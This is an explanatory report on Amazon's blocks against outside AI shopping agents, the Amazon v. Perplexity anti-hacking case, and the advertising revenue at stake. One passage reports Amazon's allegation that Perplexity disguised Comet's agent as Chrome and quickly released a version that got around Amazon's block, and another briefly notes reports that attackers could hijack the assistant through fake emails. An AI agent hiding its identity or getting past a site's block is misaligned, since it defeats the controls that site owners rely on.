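Amazon didn't announce its early additions to robots.txt, and people found them by reading the file. MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* traces the discovery of the Google entry to a LinkedIn post by Jan Caerels, a search specialist at the travel company TUI. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, then shared it more widely. On 30 July 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had changed its site's code to keep out Google's new agents and had taken similar steps against bots from Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI.

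The Google entry is the most relevant to the later dispute because Modern Retail identifies its target as Project Mariner, Google's experimental agent for using websites on a person's behalf. Amazon was therefore trying to keep out agents, as well as companies gathering training data, well over a year before Muse existed. Kaziukėnas thought the motive was competitive, because every company wanted to build its own shopping agent and none wanted to be the place where other companies' agents shop.

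The Information also searched for Amazon products with Perplexity and ChatGPT. Both tools returned other retailers' listings without linking directly to Amazon's, and the payments news site PYMNTS got the same results when it repeated the test for *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*. One would expect these results if Perplexity and OpenAI were respecting Amazon's file, but the tools may have left Amazon out for other reasons.

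On 21 August 2025, Modern Retail reported the six further additions, which covered crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others. Kaziukėnas saw these as an attempt to stop AI companies from training models on Amazon's data, and thought it came too late because the data was already in the datasets that ChatGPT and others use. He is probably right about training, but old data is much less useful for shopping, since a model trained on last year's prices still has to look up current ones.

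Amazon had already used its robots.txt file to ask Meta's crawlers to stay away 13 months before the Muse block. But a robots.txt entry applies only to the program it names, so the request did not settle whether a Meta agent could place an order for a customer.

### OpenAI: unwelcome in the store, but worth $50 billion

Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reported on 21 November that Amazon had added two more OpenAI programs to its robots.txt file. The article opens with an exchange from October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Amazon would follow Walmart and let people buy its products inside ChatGPT, or would resist. Altman said he had no idea, then added, "If I were them, I would fight back."

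Amazon had already listed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Of the two new entries, OAI-SearchBot crawls pages for OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User fetches live information from the web when someone asks ChatGPT a question. A request for a laptop under $1,000, for example, may send ChatGPT-User to a store's site. It reads pages and doesn't place orders, but listing it was the closest Amazon had come to turning away an OpenAI program working for an individual shopper. According to OpenAI's economists, ChatGPT received around 50 million shopping-related queries a day.

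The change affected Shopping Research, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI introduced the same month to compare prices and reviews. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* concluded that ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews. If robots.txt was the only obstacle, ChatGPT lost access only because OpenAI chose to comply with it. Shoppers may have been affected earlier, since ChatGPT was already failing to link to Amazon's listings in July.

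By 24 December 2025 the list had grown to dozens of AI bots, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, which summarises a CNBC story of that date.

On 27 February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a strategic partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. On 4 March, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, its feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. The research firm Forrester suggested in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon buy button, but it presented this as one of several possibilities and said it did not know how the partnership would develop.

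The partnership doesn't seem to have changed Amazon's robots.txt. *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* ("Amazon, the Strictest Father of Agents"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that in mid-October the file still listed OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, along with Anthropic's Claude-User and Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping. It would be odd for Amazon to keep restricting OpenAI, in which it had agreed to invest $50 billion, if it were only trying to hurt rival AI companies. More likely, Amazon wants to decide how any outside agent reaches its store, even a partner's.

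### Did Amazon sue Google and OpenAI, or only plan to block them?

Two claims about Google and OpenAI need correcting. The first comes from 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a story by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press that the portal carried on 16 October 2026. According to the story, Amazon had sued over Google's and OpenAI's AI assistants as well as over Comet.

This is probably a mistake. Other coverage describes blocks on Google and OpenAI but mentions a lawsuit only against Perplexity. Amazon was backing OpenAI with $50 billion, so a lawsuit against it would have been major business news. The Cailian story also appears to contain at least one other error. It says Spotify, the music service, welcomes AI agents to all its online stores, but the company in question is almost certainly Shopify.

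The second claim is that Amazon was still only planning to block Google's and OpenAI's agents in September 2026. TechSpot made this claim in a headline on 25 September, but wrote in the article that Amazon was "actively working to block" them. By then, the entry for Google's agent was at least 14 months old and the one for ChatGPT-User was ten months old.

The headline would make more sense if it meant a block like the one on Muse, where Amazon stops the agent and shows the customer a notice. Nobody appears to have reported such a notice for a Google or OpenAI agent. Amazon's known measures against those two companies are entries in robots.txt, which may have little effect on Google because its user-triggered programs generally ignore the file.

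### From a public file to a pop-up

Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, gives two reasons why Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use to block Muse. The first is that robots.txt rules apply to agents by name, and Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself. The second is that Amazon could no longer count on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorized access to computers.

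The dates support Manic's second reason. In August 2026 Amazon lost the court order that had kept Comet out, and on 10 September the appeal court refused to rehear the case. Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, citing the contract with its customers. The first reason is also sound, though a name would not have been enough to keep Muse out. If Muse had identified itself, Amazon could have listed it in robots.txt, but Meta had already refused a direct request to keep Muse off Amazon's site and might well have ignored the file too.

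Amazon had used technical blocks against AI agents before September 2026. It had accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser to get past Amazon's detection systems. With Muse, Amazon told the customer directly that the agent was breaking the terms they had accepted. The block disrupted Muse's browsing of Amazon's products as well as its purchases.

### Grok Bot

Grok Bot, from Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), carries out tasks across apps and websites, including placing orders and returning goods. On 15 October 2026, a user of X, Musk's social network, posted a screenshot of his attempt to have it buy something on Amazon. It showed a warning that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated terms he had agreed to. According to 凤凰网, his Grok Bot could no longer open Amazon's website.

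A user who complained on X that day, possibly the same person, had a bot that handled his Amazon returns and said he didn't know what to do with it now. He suggested that Musk open an "X Shop", which Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) describes as a shop where people could buy products using AI assistants.

Musk reposted the complaint and wrote that maybe they should start a competitor to Amazon, with a thinking-face emoji. There was no sign of a plan, and Cailian Press said he might only have been mocking Amazon. A competitor would need warehouses, sellers and deliveries as well as an agent, so one line on X is very weak evidence that Musk intends to start one.

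He advised having Grok Bot buy from other websites, where he said it could also find cheaper goods. That may work for someone who wants a new pushchair, but it doesn't help the user with the returns bot, who presumably has to return his Amazon purchases through Amazon.

On the same day, Musk promised that SpaceX would cover all of a user's losses if Grok Bot bought the wrong thing or leaked the user's card details. He was responding to a different post, not to Amazon's security concerns. In that post, another user said he had sent Grok Bot a photograph of a credit card and it had booked a flight for him.

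The promise is generous and could make people more willing to let an agent pay. But it was a post on X, and a usable guarantee would have to define what counts as a wrong purchase, for instance when the user's instruction was vague. The booking also used a riskier way to pay than the one Meta designed for Muse, because a photograph gives the service the real card number, whereas Muse can use a number that works only once. Even a full refund would not address Amazon's objection about consent.

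Amazon does not appear to have confirmed that it blocked Grok Bot. Some of the Grok coverage quoted its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, but she had made that statement about outside shopping apps when Amazon blocked Muse. The evidence for the block is the users' posts, the screenshot and Musk's replies, which took the complaints at face value. It is still fairly convincing, because the warning closely matches the notice Muse users had seen and Amazon's terms apply to any agent. The posts don't show whether Amazon blocked every Grok Bot user or when it started, so the block may have begun before the first reports on 15 October.

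Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, and the Grok Bot reports followed 25 days later. CNBC's coverage of 27 November gives the same order, though some summaries put Grok Bot first. Because Amazon had already applied the same rule to Meta, the Grok Bot block needs no personal explanation. Cailian Press presented it as a new quarrel between Musk and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose companies already compete in rockets and satellite internet.

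Others had suggested before Musk that Amazon's policy would help its competitors. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the ban on agents was the only chance he had seen for an Amazon competitor to grow quickly. He argued that people want agents to buy things for them but don't want to use Amazon's. A solutions architect at the advertising technology company Criteo had made a similar prediction when the first robots.txt entries were discovered, comparing Amazon to the music industry in its defensive years. They could be right, but that depends on how many customers would rather switch stores than place an Amazon order themselves. Complaints from people who already use an agent are weak evidence of what other customers would do.

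### The same demand, made in different ways

Amazon's public position hardly changed in this period. In November 2025, during the dispute over Comet, it said outside shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. It used the same words in its statement on Muse ten months later.

Amazon never ruled out a deal with the makers of shopping agents. On an earnings call in autumn 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was "having conversations" with them and expected to find ways to partner. By December it was advertising for a corporate development leader with experience in "agentic commerce". Jassy's remarks in November 2026 about admitting outside agents therefore repeated a position he had held for at least a year, and are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they might seem.

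His objection was also much the same in 2025, when he complained that many of the agents gave wrong prices, delivery times and stock information. That is a fair complaint on behalf of customers, but Amazon's restrictions may have made the problem worse, because an agent that can't read a product page has to guess the price or get it from somewhere else.

Amazon did change how much force it used, and against whom. An entry in robots.txt is a request to the company that runs a program, and most shoppers will never hear of it. The lawsuit put pressure on Perplexity. With Muse and Grok Bot, Amazon interrupted the purchase and addressed the customer, who had only asked for help with their shopping. Meta had received a request to remove Amazon before the block, but there are no reports of a similar request to xAI.

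Amazon has not explained why it treated the companies differently. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI and Google give their programs names that a website can list, whereas Amazon says Muse visited its site without one. Another may be that Muse and Grok Bot could place orders, while ChatGPT-User only reads pages. On 3 December 2026, International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reported that Amazon was still blocking third-party shopping agents such as Muse.

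## Can a store lawfully keep out an agent its customer has sent?

A store can probably keep out a customer's agent lawfully, although American courts have not given a final answer. It can set conditions for its customers, and it can usually block software it doesn't want. Amazon has so far failed to establish the more ambitious claim that a company breaks anti-hacking law when its agent uses a customer's account with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes.

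People often mix up three questions: whether an agent's visit is a computer crime, whether it breaks a contract, and whether the store may block it by technical means. A visit can be legal under criminal law and still break a contract, and a store may turn away a visitor who has neither committed a crime nor broken a contract. The appeal court's ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the main American case, concerns only the anti-hacking laws and is provisional.

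### From a warning letter to the appeal court

The dispute began before Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version of the history. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store, labelled as Google's Chrome browser, and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

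Kaba, a lawyer acting for Amazon, gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Amazon sued on Tuesday, 4 November, in a federal court in California. It accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts with an undisclosed agent and refusing to stop when told to. According to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argued that the trespass was no different for involving "code rather than a lockpick". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

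On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains one side while a lawsuit is pending. She relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after Amazon's letter. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that Chesney required no bond, partly because the order affected only one use of Comet, not the whole company.

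Chesney also refused to suspend the order during the appeal, but two appeal judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, suspended it about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). The injunction never took effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for retailers from the law firm Ballard Spahr, although some later coverage gives the impression that it kept Comet out of Amazon for months.

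The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, heard the case in Seattle on 11 June. On 4 August, it vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. Circuit Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion in case No. 26-1444.

### What the two anti-hacking laws forbid

Amazon relied on the CFAA, a mainly criminal statute from 1986 that also lets victims sue. To win, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and thereby obtained information. The computer must be "protected", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce. Amazon must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

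California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is similar but broader. It forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission.

The appeal court decided the case on the word "accessed", because the judges thought Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they didn't rule on whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. Chesney had concentrated on authorization and concluded that the customer's permission was not enough.

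### Who "accesses" Amazon when an agent shops?

The court took its definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money, using a database he was entitled to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because the law concerns entry to a computer system, or part of one, not the purpose of someone who is allowed in. Amazon can therefore succeed only if Perplexity entered Amazon's computers.

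The judges next looked at which machines communicate with each other. They drew on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. According to the brief, only the customer's browser requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange information and instructions with Comet's agent, which the court calls the Assistant, but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court found this account consistent with both companies' descriptions.

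Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers play an active role by directing the Assistant through password-protected pages. This argument is serious because hackers often work through other people's computers to hide where they are, and they are still considered to have entered the target. With Comet, however, the owner of the computer in the middle wants the visit to happen. The court held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions are not "by themselves" enough to count as entry, so a provider that did more might still be liable.

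The court also rejected the idea that the Assistant, rather than Perplexity's servers, enters Amazon on Perplexity's behalf. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or a company. They regarded the Assistant as a tool, "however advanced" it is, and concluded that the customer is the one using it. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court didn't decide whether that comparison was fair.

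Amazon gave its best answer later, in its request for a rehearing. A user may tell the Assistant only to "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the customer's stored login details and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argues, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, that this user "never chose to visit the Amazon store", so Perplexity must be the one that accessed it.

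The example shows that it is less natural to say "the user did it" when the request is vague. The example applies less well to a customer who names Amazon, or who has connected an Amazon account so that the agent can shop there. The court's reasoning seems sound for those customers, but weaker for someone who leaves the choice of store entirely to the software.

### The earlier cases

*Power Ventures*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2016, was the main obstacle for Perplexity. Power ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks, and it accessed their Facebook accounts with their consent. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and put up blocks, but Power carried on. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

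Power's case clearly resembles Comet's, and Kaba's letter quoted the 2016 ruling's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a company has lost permission. The panel distinguished the 2016 case because the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also notes that the facts differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's machine.

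*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court decision, gave Perplexity some support. The court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. But an extension that copies what is on the screen does much less than an agent that fills a basket, and the panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. Neither precedent settles the matter, and the judges said the same of the existing cases generally.

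The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were guilty of unauthorized access, its users might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who ask a browser to do their shopping. Amazon argued that the statutes already covered Perplexity's conduct, because they were meant to prevent abuses such as covert entry to private accounts. That would be persuasive if Perplexity had entered the accounts, but whether it had was in dispute.

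The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one, but this part of the ruling is harder to accept. The panel agreed that CDAFA may define access more broadly, and the statute also covers a person who causes access. Perplexity's servers determine each click, so they arguably cause what happens on Amazon's computers even if the customer's browser sends the requests. The panel answered that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user.

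### Harm and the public interest

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Chesney had ruled for Amazon on all three, but the appeal court disagreed.

Amazon said Comet's agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and didn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. The judges found this harm rather abstract. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they reasoned that a customer who gets the wrong product from Amazon may blame Amazon, but one who gets a poor result from the agent would blame the agent, having chosen to use it. The judges might be too optimistic, since customers don't always work out whose mistake it was before they complain.

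Amazon had also pointed to the risk of cyberattacks. Kaba's letter cited press reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant or trick it with fake emails. The court considered this evidence limited, but it was ruling on what Amazon had submitted, so a company with a documented theft of customer data might do better.

On the public interest, Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon replied in its rehearing request that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over how potentially destructive agents enter their secure systems. The court's view of the public interest depended partly on its view of the law, because the public gains little from banning something that is probably legal. Judges might not favour the agent if they thought its maker had broken the law.

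The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity and urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

### The refused rehearing and the new complaint

Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges, arguing in part that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). An appeals court is supposed to overturn a preliminary injunction only if the lower judge misunderstood the law or applied it in a way the evidence can't support.

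This argument is stronger on the facts than on the law. Appeal judges are free to correct a lower court on what "access" means, but they should be more cautious about replacing its view of the facts, such as how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant. *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group supporting Amazon, similarly complained that the panel had not given proper weight to evidence of Perplexity's control.

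MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused the rehearing on 10 September, ten days before the Muse block. The lawsuit continues, and there has been no trial or final judgment. In August, the court predicted from the evidence available early in the case that Amazon would probably lose its anti-hacking claims. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts.

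Amazon now alleges in an amended complaint that Perplexity's own servers contradicted a statement the company made to the Ninth Circuit, Constantin reported. If the allegation concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it is central to the August ruling. Proof that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly, for instance, would remove the main factual reason for saying that only the user gains access. The court has not yet tested the allegation.

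### Does sending an agent break a contract?

A customer who sends an agent probably breaches their contract with the store if they have agreed to terms that forbid it, such as Amazon's rules for agents, which the August ruling left in place. It is less clear whether the agent's maker has also broken that contract. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the provisions are addressed to Amazon users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". On that reading, the customer is in breach and Perplexity isn't a party. In a letter, Kaba nevertheless accused Perplexity of breaching the terms. Amazon may be able to rely on the accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024, since an account holder normally accepts the conditions. It would still have to show that this acceptance covers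 what Comet does in other people's accounts.

Amazon could also try claims that don't depend on a contract with Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several that the court left undecided. One is tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract or business relationship, for example by leading customers to break Amazon's terms. Another is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case Amazon's servers. A third is a claim under the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks.

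Other companies have lost this way after doing well under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from the professional network LinkedIn, had probably not broken that anti-hacking law. The lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). HiQ had also used fake profiles, which makes its conduct look worse than that of an agent shopping for a real customer.

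Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises an older case in comments published with McCarthy's analysis. In 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as Goldman understands the facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. RMG lost even though its customers ran the software. Goldman thinks the case might mean that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other legal grounds. The comparison is imperfect because the brokers were taking scarce tickets from other buyers, whereas most Comet users presumably just want their shopping done.

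The simplest contract remedy is to close the customer's account, but nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has done this to any Comet user, according to Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. That is understandable, since these people want to buy things from Amazon. Goldman also worries about the wider effect of enforcing such terms. If every website could make a visit unlawful by contract, ordinary people would need to check each site's rules before letting software help them, and hardly anyone would.

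### May a store simply block the agent?

A store can generally keep out an agent its customer has sent. The appeal court cancelled an order that would have kept Perplexity out, but it didn't order Amazon to let Perplexity in, so Amazon could still try to detect Perplexity's agent, Comet, and turn it away. Headlines saying that the court "allowed" Comet to shop on Amazon are therefore easy to misread. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to detect and block agents by improving their bot detection and login checks, and to tighten their terms.

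A court can, however, stop a website from blocking access in some circumstances. In an important precedent, hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its access to public profiles, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it. But anyone could read those profiles without logging in, hiQ said its whole business depended on them, and LinkedIn eventually won. An agent that wants to use a password-protected Amazon account would have a harder case. Perplexity's complaint about market dominance might support a claim under competition law, which the August ruling did not address.

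An agent that gets past the block raises a separate problem. *Van Buren* describes authorization as a gate that is either up or down, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether contract terms count as gates or only technical barriers do. Amazon would say its block on Comet was a closed gate. Wu disagrees, because the customer's password still worked and Amazon objected only to the customer's choice of software.

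Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools to download files for Oracle's licensees, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate CDAFA, because the licensees were allowed to have the files. By the same reasoning, a customer who may place an order doesn't violate the statute by using a tool the store forbids. The argument is attractive, but it takes little account of why a store cares which tool is used, which is that even an honest agent, if disguised, makes it harder to spot a thief.

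### Why Muse could come out differently

Manic's view that Amazon could no longer rely on the CFAA is roughly right for Comet, at least on the evidence the appeal court saw. It goes too far for Muse, because the August ruling depended heavily on the fact that Comet runs on the customer's computer, which Muse does not do.

| | Comet | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the customer's computer | On a virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
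| What requests pages from Amazon | The customer's browser | A browser on Meta's machines |
| What chooses the next click | Perplexity's servers, following the user's request | Meta's system, following the user's request |
| Company's response to Amazon's request | Refused to identify the agent | Declined to remove Amazon's store |
| Amazon's main response | Technical block, then a lawsuit | Technical block and a notice to the customer |

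With Muse, a machine run by Meta communicates directly with Amazon's servers. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't connect through the customer's computer, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such direct connections. If Amazon sued Meta under the CFAA, it could argue that Perplexity won because its agent connected through the customer's computer, which Muse does not do.

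Meta would still have a reasonable defence. Muse is as much a tool as Comet's Assistant, and each virtual machine serves one user, who asked for the shopping and supplied the login. Meta could say that the user is working through a rented computer. Goldman mentions a useful comparison, the copyright case *Cablevision*, about a service that recorded television programmes for subscribers on the company's own equipment. The court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A judge who found that persuasive might say that Muse's users are the ones accessing Amazon, wherever the browser runs.

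The lenity argument would also still apply when the agent runs in the cloud. If Meta were committing a crime by sending Muse to Amazon, the customer who asked for a pushchair might be helping to commit it. But Amazon's paper-towels argument would also apply to Muse. If the customer asks only for a folding pushchair under $300 and Muse picks the store, Meta makes more of the decisions than if the customer had named Amazon.

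If a court decides that Meta does access Amazon's computers, the next question would be whether that access is authorized, and *Power Ventures* would be a real problem for Meta. Facebook, as Meta was then called, won that case by arguing that its users' permission was not enough once it had told another company to stay out. Amazon has asked Meta to stay out, and Meta has declined. Meta would find it awkward to explain why Amazon should have less control over its computers than Facebook had over its own.

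Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out its user's instructions has the user's authorization, whether the browser runs on a laptop or in a data centre. The presumption would cover buying the pushchair, but it would fail if the provider used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another commercial project through the customer's login.

Under Wu's test, much would depend on what Meta does with the information Muse collects. Meta hasn't made clear whether it trains its AI on the order histories that Muse reads. If it does, Amazon could argue that Meta was no longer acting only for the customer. No court has adopted Wu's proposed test. It follows the purpose of the visit more closely than a rule about whose computer sent the request, but it would be harder for a store to use because the store can't see the customer's instructions.

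Muse's location matters much less to the contract. The customer has accepted Amazon's terms either way, and Amazon can cite them without proving who "accessed" anything. The location may even make Muse easier to block. Amazon therefore had a quicker way to stop Muse than another CFAA lawsuit, even if that lawsuit might have gone better than the one against Perplexity.

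## What does Amazon stand to lose if agents do the shopping?

Shopping agents threaten Amazon's advertising more than its sales. If Muse buys a pushchair on Amazon, Amazon still makes the sale. But sellers also pay Amazon to show their products to people who are deciding what to buy, and they have less reason to pay if an agent decides instead. Amazon's accounts showed no clear sign of this by autumn 2026, so this is mostly an inference about what would happen if many more people used agents.

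### How a sponsored listing earns money

When someone searches Amazon for a folding pushchair, some of the results are paid advertisements. Sellers bid for places in the results of particular searches and usually pay each time a shopper clicks on their listing, whether or not the shopper buys. Suppose a seller pays $1 a click and one click in 20 leads to an order. The seller then spends $20 on advertising for each pushchair sold this way, on top of Amazon's commission. Sellers have to do a calculation like this before bidding. If only one click in 40 led to an order, the advertising would cost $40 per sale, and a sensible seller would bid about half as much.

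An agent could reduce Amazon's advertising income in two ways. If it ignores sponsored listings, Amazon collects its commission on the pushchair but loses the $20 in advertising. If it instead opens every listing to compare them, sellers pay for clicks from a program that would have looked at their products anyway. A smaller share of clicks then leads to orders, so sellers bid less. Amazon could stop charging for agents' clicks, but it would have to recognise the agents first, so it has a commercial reason to want them to identify themselves.

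Amazon would probably still sell some advertising. An agent that uses a browser gets the same page as a person, including the sponsored listings, so a paid position could still help a little-known pushchair get onto the agent's shortlist. The benefit would depend on how the agent's maker tells it to treat advertisements.

Meta, which makes Muse, earns most of its money from advertising. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta intends to earn money from Muse through transaction fees. If Muse chooses which products people buy, sellers may prefer to spend their marketing budgets on influencing it. Amazon could then lose that spending to a direct competitor.

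### How much advertising money is exposed?

Advertising brought Amazon $68.6 billion in 2025, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to Herrera. In *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, Rijo (2026) calculated from Amazon's quarterly figures that advertising brought in $78.0 billion in the 12 months to September 2026.

Some of this revenue doesn't depend on people looking at search results. Amazon's *Segment Information* defines the category as advertising services sold "through programs such as sponsored ads, display, and video advertising". That includes advertisements Amazon places on other companies' websites and commercials on Prime Video, its streaming service. Muse doesn't affect the commercials shown during a film. Amazon doesn't publish the share that comes from sponsored listings in its store, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much is at risk.

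The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for 10% to 20% of US online shopping by 2030. Losing the same share of its present advertising revenue would cost Amazon roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year. That is probably too high for a business of today's size, because it assumes that video advertising would fall by as much as sponsored listings and that advertising has no effect on agents, some of which would presumably be Amazon's own. Still, losing advertising revenue would hurt Amazon more than losing the same amount of ordinary sales, since it doesn't have to buy, store and deliver anything to show an advertisement.

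Amazon's advertising revenue grew by only 11% in the third quarter of 2026, the slowest rate in nearly four years, according to Sunil (2026) in *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses*. It had grown by 26% in the second quarter. Jassy said outside agents were not the cause, and the figures mostly support him. Amazon had moved Prime Day, its big annual sale, from July to June in most large countries, which shifted revenue from the third quarter to the second. Across the two quarters, advertising revenue grew by about 18%.

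That is still lower than the 22% Amazon had been reporting, excluding currency effects, and its forecast for the holiday quarter was also in the high teens. Growth may have slowed a little for reasons other than Prime Day. Muse is unlikely to be one of them, because it had access to Amazon for only twelve days of the quarter.

Dan Marc, who runs the retail advertising company Footprints AI, expects stores such as Amazon to sign their largest advertisers to multiyear agreements and offer bigger discounts, Sunil reports. Marc works in the business, so he may know what advertisers are asking for, but this is a prediction. *Crossed Wires* (Sidley, 2026) goes further, calling the Muse block the start of a "volcanic disruption" in online retail. One quarter of slower growth, affected by the timing of Prime Day, is little evidence for that.

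Amazon did not mention advertising in its September complaints about Muse. The evidence that it worries about advertising comes mainly from Herrera's unnamed sources on the talks with Meta. Those sources are probably right, since few companies would ignore a threat to a tenth of their revenue.

### Add-on sales, browsing data and the customer

Amazon could also lose unplanned purchases. Someone looking for a pushchair may see a rain cover and add it to the basket, whereas an agent told to buy a pushchair should buy only that. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, puts Amazon among the retailers that want to keep human attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest add-on purchases. The size of this loss is unknown, and some of it would be money saved by shoppers. An agent could also find useful add-ons if the user wanted them, for example by checking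 whether the pushchair needs a separate adapter for a car seat.

Amazon would also lose browsing data. A person who opens six pushchair listings, lingers over two and comes back the next day to buy the cheaper one shows Amazon a good deal about their taste and budget. An agent that reads 40 listings in a minute leaves a record of how it compares products, which may reveal little about the customer. Amazon would still know what the customer bought and where it was delivered, but it would know less about what they nearly bought, information that helps it choose recommendations and advertisements.

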